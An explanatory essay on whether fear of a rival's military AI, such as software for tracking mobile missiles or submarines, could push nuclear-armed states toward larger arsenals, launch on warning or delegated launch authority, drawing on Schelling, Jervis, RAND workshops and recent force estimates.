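# How fear of a rival's AI could change nuclear posture

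## What is a nuclear posture, and what is a second strike?

A state's nuclear posture consists of what nuclear forces it has, where they are, how ready they are, who can order their use, and under what plans. Nine states have nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists page that is updated as estimates change, estimates that these states had roughly 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, about 86 percent of them American and Russian. Warhead counts alone reveal little about posture, because one state may keep its missiles armed and ready to launch within minutes, while another stores its warheads inside a mountain, a rail journey away from its missiles.

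AI matters to nuclear posture because governments choose their postures based on what they think rivals can do. A rival with good enough AI might find hidden launchers, break into the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down warheads in flight. Experts disagree about how much of this is possible, but a government may act on the belief that a rival has these abilities before anyone knows whether it does. The question is whether this belief can change a country's nuclear posture, and how much danger that change adds.

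### Deterrence by retaliation

No state can reliably stop a large missile attack, so nuclear-armed states rely on threatening any attacker with nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if enough of their weapons would survive an attack to carry it out. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This capability has to withstand a counterforce attack, which targets a state's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities.

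The total a state owns is therefore a poor guide to how well it deters. A rough formula for the warheads that would reach their targets in retaliation is

R = N × s × c × d

where N is the number of warheads the state could use, s the share that survives the first attack, c the share of survivors whose crews receive a valid launch order, and d the share of those that get past the attacker's defences. Suppose one state has 1,000 warheads at fixed, known sites and would lose 95 percent of them. It has 50 left. A state with 200 well-hidden warheads that would lose a fifth has 160.

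The fears about AI concern all three shares. Finding weapons lowers s, disabling command networks lowers c, and better interception lowers d. Because the shares multiply, moderate pessimism about each one sharply reduces the result. A planner who puts all three at 0.9 expects 73 percent of the force to get through, while one who puts all three at 0.5 expects 12.5 percent. These figures are invented, and the factors would not be so separate in a real attack, but they show how a cautious planner can doubt a large arsenal without believing that any one technology could defeat it.

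Nobody has fixed how many arriving warheads count as unacceptable damage. China's government says it keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires, but according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, it has never defined that minimum. If both sides trust their second strike, neither gains much by striking first when war looks possible, a condition strategists call crisis stability.

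### What protects the weapons

The United States has spread its long-range nuclear weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers since the early 1960s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes this arrangement, usually called the triad. Russia and China also have all three, and unlike the United States, both put some long-range missiles on trucks. These kinds of basing differ in how they protect the weapons and how they can fail.

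**Silos.** A silo is a hardened underground tube with a heavy lid. Anyone with commercial satellite pictures can find one, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, regards that fixed position as a weakness. Silos are protected by their concrete and their number. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, count 400 American missiles in silos, plus 50 empty silos that the Air Force keeps "warm" for reloading. If one incoming warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 96 percent chance. An attacker that aimed two at each loaded silo would use 800 warheads and still leave about 16 missiles intact. China doesn't have that many warheads in its whole stockpile. Russia does, but the attack would use nearly half of its deployed warheads. A silo missile can also escape destruction if it is launched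 before the attack arrives, and much of the danger discussed in later sections comes from that option.

**Mobile launchers and bombers** survive an attack by being away from their bases when it comes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) counts 198 of Russia's 324 nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles on trucks. At least five of the divisions that operate these missiles also have a laser called Peresvet, which is officially there to cover their movements. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think one of its uses may be to blind spy satellites. China also disperses launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not stop it from retaliating with at least some missiles. Trucks in their garrisons and bombers parked at their bases lack the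 protection of being dispersed or hidden.

Bombers survive an attack by taking off or scattering before it hits them. Since 2019 American crews have practised moving between many small airfields, some in Canada, so that an attacker has more places to hit. This fails against an opponent that can find and strike aircraft faster than they can take off. Unlike missiles, bombers can be called back after launch.

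**Submarines.** Submarines are hard to find at sea. The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines, of which eight to ten are usually at sea, each with around 90 warheads. If an attack destroyed every American silo, bomber base and submarine port at once, the submarines at sea would still carry some 700 to 900 warheads, more than China has in total. But an attacker who found and sank one would eliminate around 90 warheads. Submarines in port are easy targets, and those on patrol are harder to send orders to than silos, which are connected by cable.

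Search technology most threatens mobile missiles and submarines, because they rely mainly on hiding for protection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls an adversary's use of AI to track such forces continuously "especially destabilizing". He argues that reliable tracking could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate and so increase the incentive to strike first. A state can lose that confidence even if its submarines remain as hard to find as before.

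### Readiness and the power to launch

A weapon's alert level is how quickly it could be launched after an order, which depends partly on whether its warhead is already mounted. American silo missiles are at the high end, ready to launch within minutes. China describes its ordinary alert as "moderate", and analysts have reconstructed six stages that its missile forces would go through in a crisis. The first is day-to-day readiness. The next three are classes of preparation, during which bases tighten security and bring their crews to maximum readiness. In the fifth, a preparatory order gives the timing and sends mobile units to their launch sites. Units may launch only at the sixth stage, when the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands China's armed forces, issues the formal order.

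Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the satellites, radars, command posts, radio links, codes and people that carry warnings, decisions and launch orders. Shanahan counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone. An attacker may find these systems easier to target than the weapons. Each group of 50 American silos depends on five launch control centres, so 45 centres control all 450 silos. If those centres are lost, Air Force crews aboard Navy aircraft can send the launch command. Russia has fitted missiles at one base, Yurya, with transmitters instead of warheads, apparently to broadcast launch codes in flight if other links fail.

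States also differ in who may order a launch. In the United States, only the president has that authority. In Russia, according to Kristensen and colleagues, three people are believed to have the briefcases that can authorise a launch, and President Putin's order needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. Under any of these arrangements, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off could prevent retaliation even if every missile survived. One remedy is delegated authority, which is permission given in advance for subordinates or an automatic system to launch under set conditions.

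Another remedy is to retaliate sooner. Launch on warning (LOW) means launching a retaliatory strike on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead lands. Chinese military writers use the term "early warning counterstrike" for a capability close to it. "Launch under attack" is used less consistently. American officials have generally meant a launch that waits until different kinds of sensor confirm the attack, though still before impact, while some other writers reserve the phrase for a launch after the first explosions. The alternative to all of these is to ride out the attack and retaliate with what is left, which is the purest form of a second strike and depends most heavily on the forces that survive.

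### Thirty minutes

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly the 10,000 kilometres or so between the American and Russian heartlands. A defender who means to launch on warning has to fit everything into that time. In round figures, for an attack on American silos:

- **Minutes 0 to 5.** The missiles' engines burn. Infrared satellites pick up the heat within a minute or so, and operators start to count the launches and estimate where the missiles are going.
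- **Minutes 5 to 10.** Officers judge whether the alarm is real, alert the leader and bring senior advisers onto a call.
- **Minutes 10 to 15.** The warheads, now coasting through space, rise over the horizon of ground radars. This is the first confirmation from a different kind of sensor.
- **Minutes 15 to 20.** The leader hears the options and decides. With a slow start, this may be all the time there is; with a fast one, perhaps ten minutes.
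- **Minutes 20 to 25.** The order goes out. Crews check that it is genuine and turn their keys, and the missiles leave.
- **About minute 30.** The attacking warheads land, on empty silos if the defender has launched.

Missiles from a submarine close to the coast can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which may leave no time for a considered decision. Estimates of decision time also assume that the sensors work and that the people reading them believe what they see. A leader who expects a rival to blind the satellites or jam the communications has reason to expect even less time.

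A force that stores its warheads separately from its missiles cannot take part in this race on an ordinary day. It relies on concealment and on the expectation that tension would rise for weeks before an attack. Kristensen and colleagues argue that a nuclear attack on China without a preceding crisis is unlikely, so China would have time to mount its warheads, and that it does not need missiles on peacetime alert to retaliate credibly.

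### American, Russian and Chinese forces in 2026

The figures below come from the three Notebooks published in 2026. "Total" includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with aircraft that could quickly carry them, so some may not be ready for use within minutes.

| | Total warheads | Of which usable by the military | Deployed | Usual readiness |
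|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 5,042 | about 3,700 | about 1,770 | Silo missiles ready within minutes; four or five submarines on "hard alert"; bombers not loaded |
| Russia | about 5,420 | about 4,400 | about 1,796 | Silo and submarine missiles ready within minutes; bombers not loaded; short-range warheads in storage |
| China | about 620 | about 620 | perhaps 34 | Nearly all warheads stored apart from their launchers |

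Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high operational alert. Nearly all are American or Russian.

The Chinese entries are the least reliable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) attaches "considerable uncertainty" to the figure of 34, which rests partly on American intelligence reports about exercises and on private remarks by American officials about submarine patrols. The Stockholm yearbook gives the same number, but the same analysts wrote both, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. The true figure might be lower. Xi Jinping has purged much of the leadership of China's missile force, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would routinely give warheads to officers he has been dismissing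 for corruption. Either way, nearly all Chinese warheads are thought to be in storage, and mounting even a few hundred of them would change China's posture more than building the same number and storing them.

Some of these settings can change much faster than others. New START, the treaty that capped deployed American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that without it, loading Russia's bombers would take hours or days, putting more warheads on its submarines could take months, and changing the load on every land-based missile could take several years. The United States could bring another four or five submarines to full alert within hours or days. New silos and submarines take years or decades to build. A government that fears what a rival's AI might do in the 2030s therefore has to begin the slow changes well before it can know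 whether the fear is justified. A government that becomes afraid in the middle of a crisis has time only to raise alert levels, plan for earlier launch and widen the authority to fire.

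## Why react to an AI capability that may never exist?

A government that waits for proof that a rival's AI can find its missiles may get the proof too late to respond. The case for acting earlier doesn't depend on the feared capability being likely, or even possible. It rests on four premises:

1. A planner cannot observe a rival's software, and so cannot tell how well it works.
2. Nuclear forces take a decade or more to build, while software can improve within months.
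3. Underestimating the threat could cost a state its deterrent, while overestimating it mostly wastes money.
4. The rival gains from ambiguity, so its denials carry little weight.

If all four premises hold, a cautious government should start changing its nuclear posture while the threat is still speculative. However, each premise is only partly true, and they do not determine which change the government should make.

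### How well the premises hold

Satellite photographs can reveal a rival's new silo but not an improvement in the software the rival uses to sort its own satellite pictures. That software cannot destroy a launcher by itself. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a paper for the American research institute RAND, draws on a model of what an attacker would need even if it knew exactly where a mobile launcher was. Because the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight, an attacker firing from ten minutes away would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to cover it. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could be enough. A planner who cannot judge the software can therefore still watch for the weapons and sensors it would have to work with. These give only a rough upper limit on the threat,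 because a rival may already have suitable missiles nearby for conventional war.

AI could improve much faster than militaries buy new weapons. Participants in one of RAND's workshops assumed that future weapons would resemble those already in development because militaries buy slowly. Long construction times are a reason to start building early, but they don't justify putting forces on alert early, because militaries can raise alert levels quickly.

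States also have a reason to wait, because a force designed against one kind of AI may not suit the next. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from the standard economic result that uncertainty about an irreversible investment favours delay, but the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting. Tan models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks, and assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. A nuclear-armed state that builds new forces late is rarely so badly off, because it keeps some of its deterrent. The more weapons it already has that could survive an attack, the longer it can safely wait.

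Preparing for a rival's AI capability can be worthwhile even if the capability probably doesn't exist. Let p be the chance that it is real, L the loss if it is real and the state has not prepared, and C the cost of preparing. If preparing would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. A state that thinks losing its deterrent would be 100 times worse than wasting money on launchers should therefore buy them if p is above 1 percent.

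The rule gives a different answer when preparing means being ready to launch sooner. C then includes a higher chance of accidental nuclear war, a loss about as large as L. Suppose a planner thinks the capability has a 20 percent chance of being real, and that the rival would have a 1 percent chance each year of using it if so. The annual chance of a disarming attack is then 0.2 percent. A faster posture that adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of accidental war leaves the state worse off, even if it deters the attack completely. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument supports building extra launchers much better than it supports preparing to launch sooner. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) makes the general point that the main drawbacks of reacting quickly and severely to a rival's arms are lost cooperation and a greater danger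 of needless arms races and wars, rather than the price of the weapons.

Geist and Lohn argue that ambiguity may help a state get its way in a crisis, because its opponents need only fear that it could disarm them. The state may also want the capability for an unrelated reason. The United States wants to be able to track a minor nuclear power's mobile missiles, but Russia and China worry that a more advanced version of that capability could endanger theirs as well. Even if the United States sincerely assured them that they were not the target, they could still be exposed.

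But ambiguity is dangerous for the rival too, because a state that expects to be disarmed may shoot first. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compared the problem to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, Schelling argued, the other should buy it for him, because only then can they do business. Jervis gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when Khrushchev offered to withdraw the Soviet missiles and also stressed to Kennedy that he knew the Soviet Union could not attack the United States successfully, so the Americans had no reason to strike first. A rival with AI may well prefer to reassure the other side too, but it would struggle to do so convincingly because the other side cannot check the software.

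### A hundred launchers

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and wants at least 10 to survive an attack. Its planners think there is an 80 percent chance that the rival's tracking is mediocre and a 20 percent chance that it is excellent. Each launcher would have a 50 percent chance of being destroyed in an attack if the tracking is mediocre, and a 95 percent chance if it is excellent.

The state has a nearly one in five chance of being left with fewer than 10 launchers, even though the average number of survivors is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 41. If the tracking is excellent, the state should expect only five to survive, and the chance that 10 or more survive is about 3 percent. A planner who gave every launcher an independent 41 percent chance of surviving would put the chance of falling short of 10 at less than one in a billion. That estimate is far too low because the launchers' chances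 are not independent. If the tracking is better than expected, it is better against all of them.

Against excellent tracking, the state needs 200 launchers to expect 10 survivors, but this gives it only about a 55 percent chance of keeping at least 10. To be 95 percent sure, it needs 311. A less demanding planner, who wants 95 percent confidence across both possibilities together, needs 237. So a threat that planners think is probably not real can justify doubling or tripling the force.

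These figures assume that, for a given quality of tracking, each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. That is unlikely if launchers share a base, a road network or a radio link. The table shows the chance that at least 10 survive excellent tracking under three assumptions. In every column, each launcher has a 5 percent chance of surviving.

| Launchers | Each launcher's fate is independent | Groups of ten share a fate | All share one fate |
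|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 40% | 5% |
| 200 | 55% | 64% | 5% |
| 310 | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| 590 | over 99% | 95% | 5% |

When launchers survive or are lost in groups, a small force has a better chance of keeping enough of them, because only one group needs to survive. But a state that wants to be nearly certain that enough will survive needs 590 launchers instead of 311. If a single weakness exposes every launcher at once, no number is enough, and the state needs a different kind of protection. It could vary its bases, communications and types of weapon, or plan to launch before the attack lands.

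Under older assumptions about missile accuracy, a state could protect itself by building more missiles. Schelling imagined a state that needed 100 missiles to survive, facing an attacker whose missiles each had a 50 percent chance of destroying one. With 200 missiles, the state could force the attacker to fire just over 200. With 400 it could force the attacker to fire more than 800, and with 800 more than 2,400. Each doubling of the state's force more than doubled the number of missiles the attacker had to fire. But if each attacking missile had a 95 percent chance of destroying its target, one shot at each of those 800 missiles would leave about 40, fewer than the 100 the state needed. A planner who takes that accuracy seriously can no longer rely on numbers as earlier planners could.

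### Capabilities that nearly work

Geist and Lohn concluded that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They also suggested that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already works. They based their paper on three workshops in May and June 2017, which had 16, 19 and 15 participants. The participants came from AI research, nuclear security and government.

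On this argument, the danger comes from uncertainty about whether a system for tracking missile launchers works. Nobody has a reason to act on a system that plainly fails, and if it plainly works, the weaker state knows it is vulnerable and may give way. When it is unclear how well the system works, neither side knows how an attack would end. The attacker may see a window of a few minutes in which it could catch the launchers, and feel pressure to strike. The defender may see weapons suited to such an attack gathering around its borders and conclude that it has to use its missiles or lose them.

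Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops disagreed about how much to worry, and the two researchers sort them into three camps. The Complacents thought that finding hidden weapons would be too hard even for advanced AI. The Alarmists thought that AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or that fear of this would be enough to push a threatened state to enlarge its arsenal or strike first. The Subversionists stressed how easily an opponent can fool an AI system. At the second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, replied that states could use such fakes to hide their launchers. These are informed opinions from small meetings held before most of the recent progress in AI. They show that belief in the capability could plausibly matter, but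 not that any government has acted on that belief.

One reason to expect exaggerated beliefs about a rival's AI is that people tend to overestimate a new technology at first, as Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it too little, even as it improves, and experience eventually brings their opinion into line with its performance. Horowitz is mainly concerned with how militaries judge their own systems. A rival's planners have less evidence to correct their beliefs, since they may see the budgets and public demonstrations but seldom the failed tests.

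### Reciprocal fear

So far only one side has been afraid. When both are, each side's precautions can frighten the other. In his RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could push two rational players into a war neither wants. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

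Surprisingly, fear does not build up in Schelling's first model. He gives peace a value of 1 to each player. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each player also has a known probability P of attacking when he shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. Leaving aside a player's own chance of such a mistake, which doesn't affect the comparison,

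value of striking first = h(1 − P)

value of holding back = (1 − P) − hP

Striking first is better only if P is greater than 1 − h. If h is 0.5, a player can tolerate any P up to 0.5. When both players' P is below that limit, both hold back, and their worries about each other's worries don't change that. If either player's P exceeds the limit, both attack.

In this model, a feared capability would raise h, the advantage of surprise. If both sides came to believe that h was 0.9, the tolerable chance of a mistaken attack would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. Two states that had lived with the same small risk of accident for years could then find it intolerable, even though neither had become more hostile.

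Fear does build up once Schelling adds an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss an attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. With the same equipment, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A player who becomes more afraid of attack will therefore accept more false alarms, which raises his chance of attacking by mistake. This gives the other player more to fear, and he adjusts his own system in the same way.

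Suppose each side raises its chance of attacking by mistake by half of any increase in the other's. If some new fear adds three percentage points to one side's chance, that side ends up four points higher and the other two points higher. If each side matched the other's increase in full, both chances would keep rising. Schelling notes that a side can also respond by lowering its chance. A mistaken attack on an alert opponent is less likely to achieve surprise, so it would turn out worse for the attacker, and this can be a reason to accept fewer false alarms.

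Launch on warning is a real counterpart to the model, but the model is too pessimistic because a political leader normally decides whether to launch after an alarm. The model applies more directly to the difficulty of reaching an agreement. Both sides would gain from less sensitive systems, but the important settings are instructions, such as how long to wait to be sure, and Schelling points out that the other side may be unable to observe them. Inspectors could count every radar and still not know what its operators had orders to do. Tracking software adds more hidden rules.

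### The security dilemma

Schelling's players are already close to war. Jervis explains how similar pressures work in peacetime, as states buy weapons over years. He defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. It can arise even when both sides only want to keep what they have.

In Jervis's account, even a false fear can change what leaders do, because they act on how vulnerable they feel. Before 1914, most European leaders believed that the attacker had the advantage and that a war would be short. So they bought arms quickly in response to each other's purchases, and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely. Trench warfare then proved them wrong. Jervis argues that if they had known how strong the defence was, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory.

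He also explains why some states can safely wait for better evidence. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait so long. A state with many submarines at sea is closer to Britain's position, and one with a small land-based force that might be found is closer to Austria's. The dilemma also eases when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. AI for tracking launchers is hard to classify this way, since the same system could be used against a small nuclear power or a large one.

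Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that a perceived technological imbalance can intensify the security dilemma. A state worried about its second strike might diversify its forces or adopt launch on warning or launch under attack. Horowitz suggests that leaders who expect AI to speed up conventional war may fear losing before they can make a considered decision, and so prefer to launch on warning or delegate authority in advance.

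The evidence for these links is weaker than the reasoning. Su and colleagues say that AI has not yet been directly associated with efforts to build the early warning that such postures need. They also say that emerging technologies such as AI drive much of the modernisation of nuclear arsenals, but they cite a survey of world nuclear forces, and a list of new weapons cannot by itself show why a state bought them.

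Su and colleagues' account of the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 raises the same difficulty. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan an incentive to use AI to respond faster. But a fast missile crossing a short distance would have left about as little time with ordinary guidance.

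### Objections

States ignore many speculative threats. Horowitz observes that militaries are often conservative about new technology and that leaders dislike limiting their own options. Officers who distrust their own side's AI may also distrust reports of the rival's. In the launcher example, though, a 20 percent suspicion is enough for planners to respond if their government is willing to pay. Jervis expects governments to differ in that willingness. Pressing needs at home make a state behave as if it were less vulnerable, and after the First World War France gave up more for security against Germany than Britain did. Uncertainty should therefore lead some states to respond and not others. Horowitz expects states with little confidence in their second strike to take the greatest risks with AI in their own nuclear forces, although he says there is too little evidence yet to test such claims.

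A more serious difficulty is that the rival will doubt its own untested system. Horowitz notes that an attack on mobile launchers requires tracking them all at once, passing their positions to weapons and hitting them before they move, while the defender tries to hide them. So much could go wrong, he argues, that an attacker would probably hesitate. In the launcher example, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers independently has only a 0.6 percent chance of destroying them all. It would need a 99.9 percent chance against each one to have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. A capability can therefore alarm the defender long before the attacker would trust it.

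This is a good reason to think the danger of a deliberate disarming attack is small. It is less reassuring to the defender, who cannot see the attacker's doubts and may worry that its launchers share a weakness. If all 100 launchers survive or fail together, the attacker's chance of destroying every one rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent. In a crisis, an attacker may also accept less than complete success. Once it believes war is coming anyway, it compares a risky first strike with being struck first rather than with peace.

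Fear can also lead a state to hide its forces better without making them quicker to launch. The Subversionists at RAND's workshops thought a state could regain trust in its second strike if it was confident it could fool the rival's AI. Participants at the third workshop preferred to attack the sensors and communications that supply the AI with data. Hiding is the safer response because it protects the weapons without shortening anyone's time to decide. But a state cannot test its decoys against software it has never seen, so it may hide its launchers well and still doubt that they are hidden. Geist and Lohn also raise the possibility that a state that believes it can fool a rival's warning system might be more tempted to strike first.

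### Changing posture and preventive attack

Some writers expect fear of a rival's AI to lead to war, not just a new nuclear posture. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if states believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to attack before a rival obtains it. The incentive is greatest when the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI that way.

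A preventive attack of this kind aims to stop the rival from developing the capability, while a state that changes its posture accepts that the capability may arrive and tries to keep its ability to retaliate. The motive for preventive attack is strongest before the rival succeeds, but a new posture may last for decades afterwards. Unlike a war, a higher alert level can be reversed if the fear fades.

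Posture can still make an attack more or less likely. A state that hides its weapons well has less reason to attack a rival's AI programme, at least if it fears being disarmed. Launch on warning offers similar reassurance at a higher risk, because forces that can launch within minutes of a warning can also launch without one. This makes it easier to pre-empt, or strike first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. Bismarck, whom Jervis quotes, called preventive war "suicide from fear of death". But he also said that no government that regarded war as inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the time.

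## Which AI capabilities are feared, and how real are they?

A government might fear that a rival could use AI to track its mobile launchers, find its submarines, shoot down its missiles, cripple its NC3 through cyber attack, or plan and decide faster than the government can. No state can disarm a large nuclear power by these means today. Experts disagree about whether AI could make this possible within about ten years.

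Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead in AI could build what it needs for a disarming strike. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt this. They said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that deterrence would probably survive, but that states trying to protect it might race to build weapons, run their forces less safely and let lower-ranking officers launch. Pimpale expects similar reactions, including larger arsenals and more reliance on launch on warning, well before anyone finishes building the feared systems.

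### What a disarming strike requires

Pimpale lists six things that an attacker must achieve at the same time:

1. Prevent launch on warning, by striking very quickly or by disabling the warning system.
2. Find and destroy the submarines at sea.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy the silos, each of which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

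Good missile defence can make up for failures in the other capabilities on the list. Suppose a first strike destroyed 95 percent of China's roughly 620 warheads and China launched the remaining 31. A defence that stopped 90 percent of those would let about three through. Whether an attacker would count that as success is a political question. Winter-Levy says most academics think a first strike is pointless without near-certainty of destroying everything, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating. American policy, however, has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and a defender has to allow for a rival that thinks this way.

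Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept the six requirements out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is uneconomical. A country whose AI did most of its design, testing and paperwork could build far more cheaply than its rivals. In Pimpale's example, the interceptor's price drops to $100,000, which makes it cheaper than the missile it stops.

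That is a hundredfold drop, but the article forecasts only a tenfold one, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. Even a tenfold drop would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain. For a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut spending on assembly, materials and parts by 68 to 80 percent. Some of this is possible, because engineering and testing make up much of the price of parts. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its hardware may cost only a few thousand. But a tenfold drop would require similar savings across most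 of the supply chain.

Fear of disarming strikes predates fear of AI. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes a 2006 article in which the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press imagined a surprise American attack on Russian forces at low alert. The attack would target 799 aim points with 2,890 warheads, far more than the roughly 1,770 the United States now deploys. Lieber and Press thought Russia's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond, by which time most of their weapons would be gone. In 2017 they argued that accurate missiles and better sensors were making it harder to protect weapons by hardening or hiding them.

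In his 2020 article *Living with Uncertainty*, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and found that China's ability to retaliate after a first strike had never been assured. He inferred that China had set itself a low standard for deterrence. If so, China has relied partly on its rivals' doubts that an attack would fully succeed, and better tracking could reduce those doubts. China's arsenal has roughly tripled since he wrote, so his results may no longer hold.

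### Tracking mobile launchers

Pimpale considers this the most achievable of the capabilities, with good reason. A launcher is a large truck that drives on roads. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites build detailed images from radar echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Even commercial ones can now pick out moving trucks. AI would sort the images and combine them with photographs and intercepted signals. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably already collects more of this data than its analysts can read. It also has plenty of pictures of Chinese launchers to train software on, since China parades them through Beijing.

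The difficulty of finding a mobile launcher depends heavily on how often satellites pass overhead. Pimpale says they now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. In that time, a launcher averaging 60 kilometres an hour could move anywhere within a circle of 2,800 square kilometres. If satellites passed every three minutes, the circle would shrink to 28 square kilometres. Roads and mountains would narrow the search further. The United States is working on a radar constellation meant to give persistent coverage, with the first launches planned for 2028.

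Even with frequent images, an attacker would still have to tell launchers from other traffic. In a region with 100 launchers and a million ordinary lorries, software that recognised 99 percent of launchers and mistook only one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 lorries. The attacker could avoid these false alarms by following each launcher from its garrison, but would have to keep track of it through every tunnel and under every bridge.

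The defender can cheaply make its mobile launchers harder to track. Lalwani suggests netting over roads, decoy vehicles, and short moves at night or under cloud. Pimpale, who draws on a 2025 study of mobile missiles by Thomas MacDonald, thinks a defender could within months cover a few hundred miles of remote road with metal mesh fine enough to block radar. Cloth over the mesh would block cameras. An attacker might then use satellite lasers to detect exhaust fumes, and the defender might switch to electric launchers or sealed tunnels. The defender would then be paying for an expensive network of fixed shelters, even though it chose trucks because they were cheap and hard to find. The launchers are most exposed in the months before the nets go up, so an attacker has a strong reason to keep its tracking secret.

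Recent wars offer some evidence. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the American think tank CSIS, treats Israel's 2025 attacks on Iranian missile forces and Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers as signs that China's forces are more vulnerable than one would expect from their numbers. But Israel reduced Iran's missile fire without ending it, and Ukraine hit bombers parked at known bases. A disarming strike would have to do much better against launchers that had already scattered. American planners have similar worries about their own non-nuclear launchers in the Pacific. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats whether those launchers would survive against Chinese forces as an open question.

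In peacetime an attacker hardly needs AI to find these launchers, because Russia and China keep them in known garrisons. Pimpale therefore thinks a strike without a preceding crisis would be the easiest to carry out. But such a strike is unlikely, and in a crisis the launchers would disperse and become harder to find.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, so navies search mainly by sound. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean is noisy and distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy describes how AI might help find them by picking out faint patterns in data from sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites that look for surface wakes. Underwater drones could follow a submarine once another sensor had found it.

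Better software cannot recover a signal that never reaches a sensor. A submarine's magnetic signature weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away takes a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive. Pimpale mentions a Chinese magnetic detector from 2017 with a range of about six kilometres, which could cover 113 square kilometres. Covering ten million square kilometres of ocean would take about 88,000 of these detectors, and American submarines have several times that area to hide in. Covering the Yellow Sea, one of the places where China is thought to operate its missile submarines, would take about 3,400.

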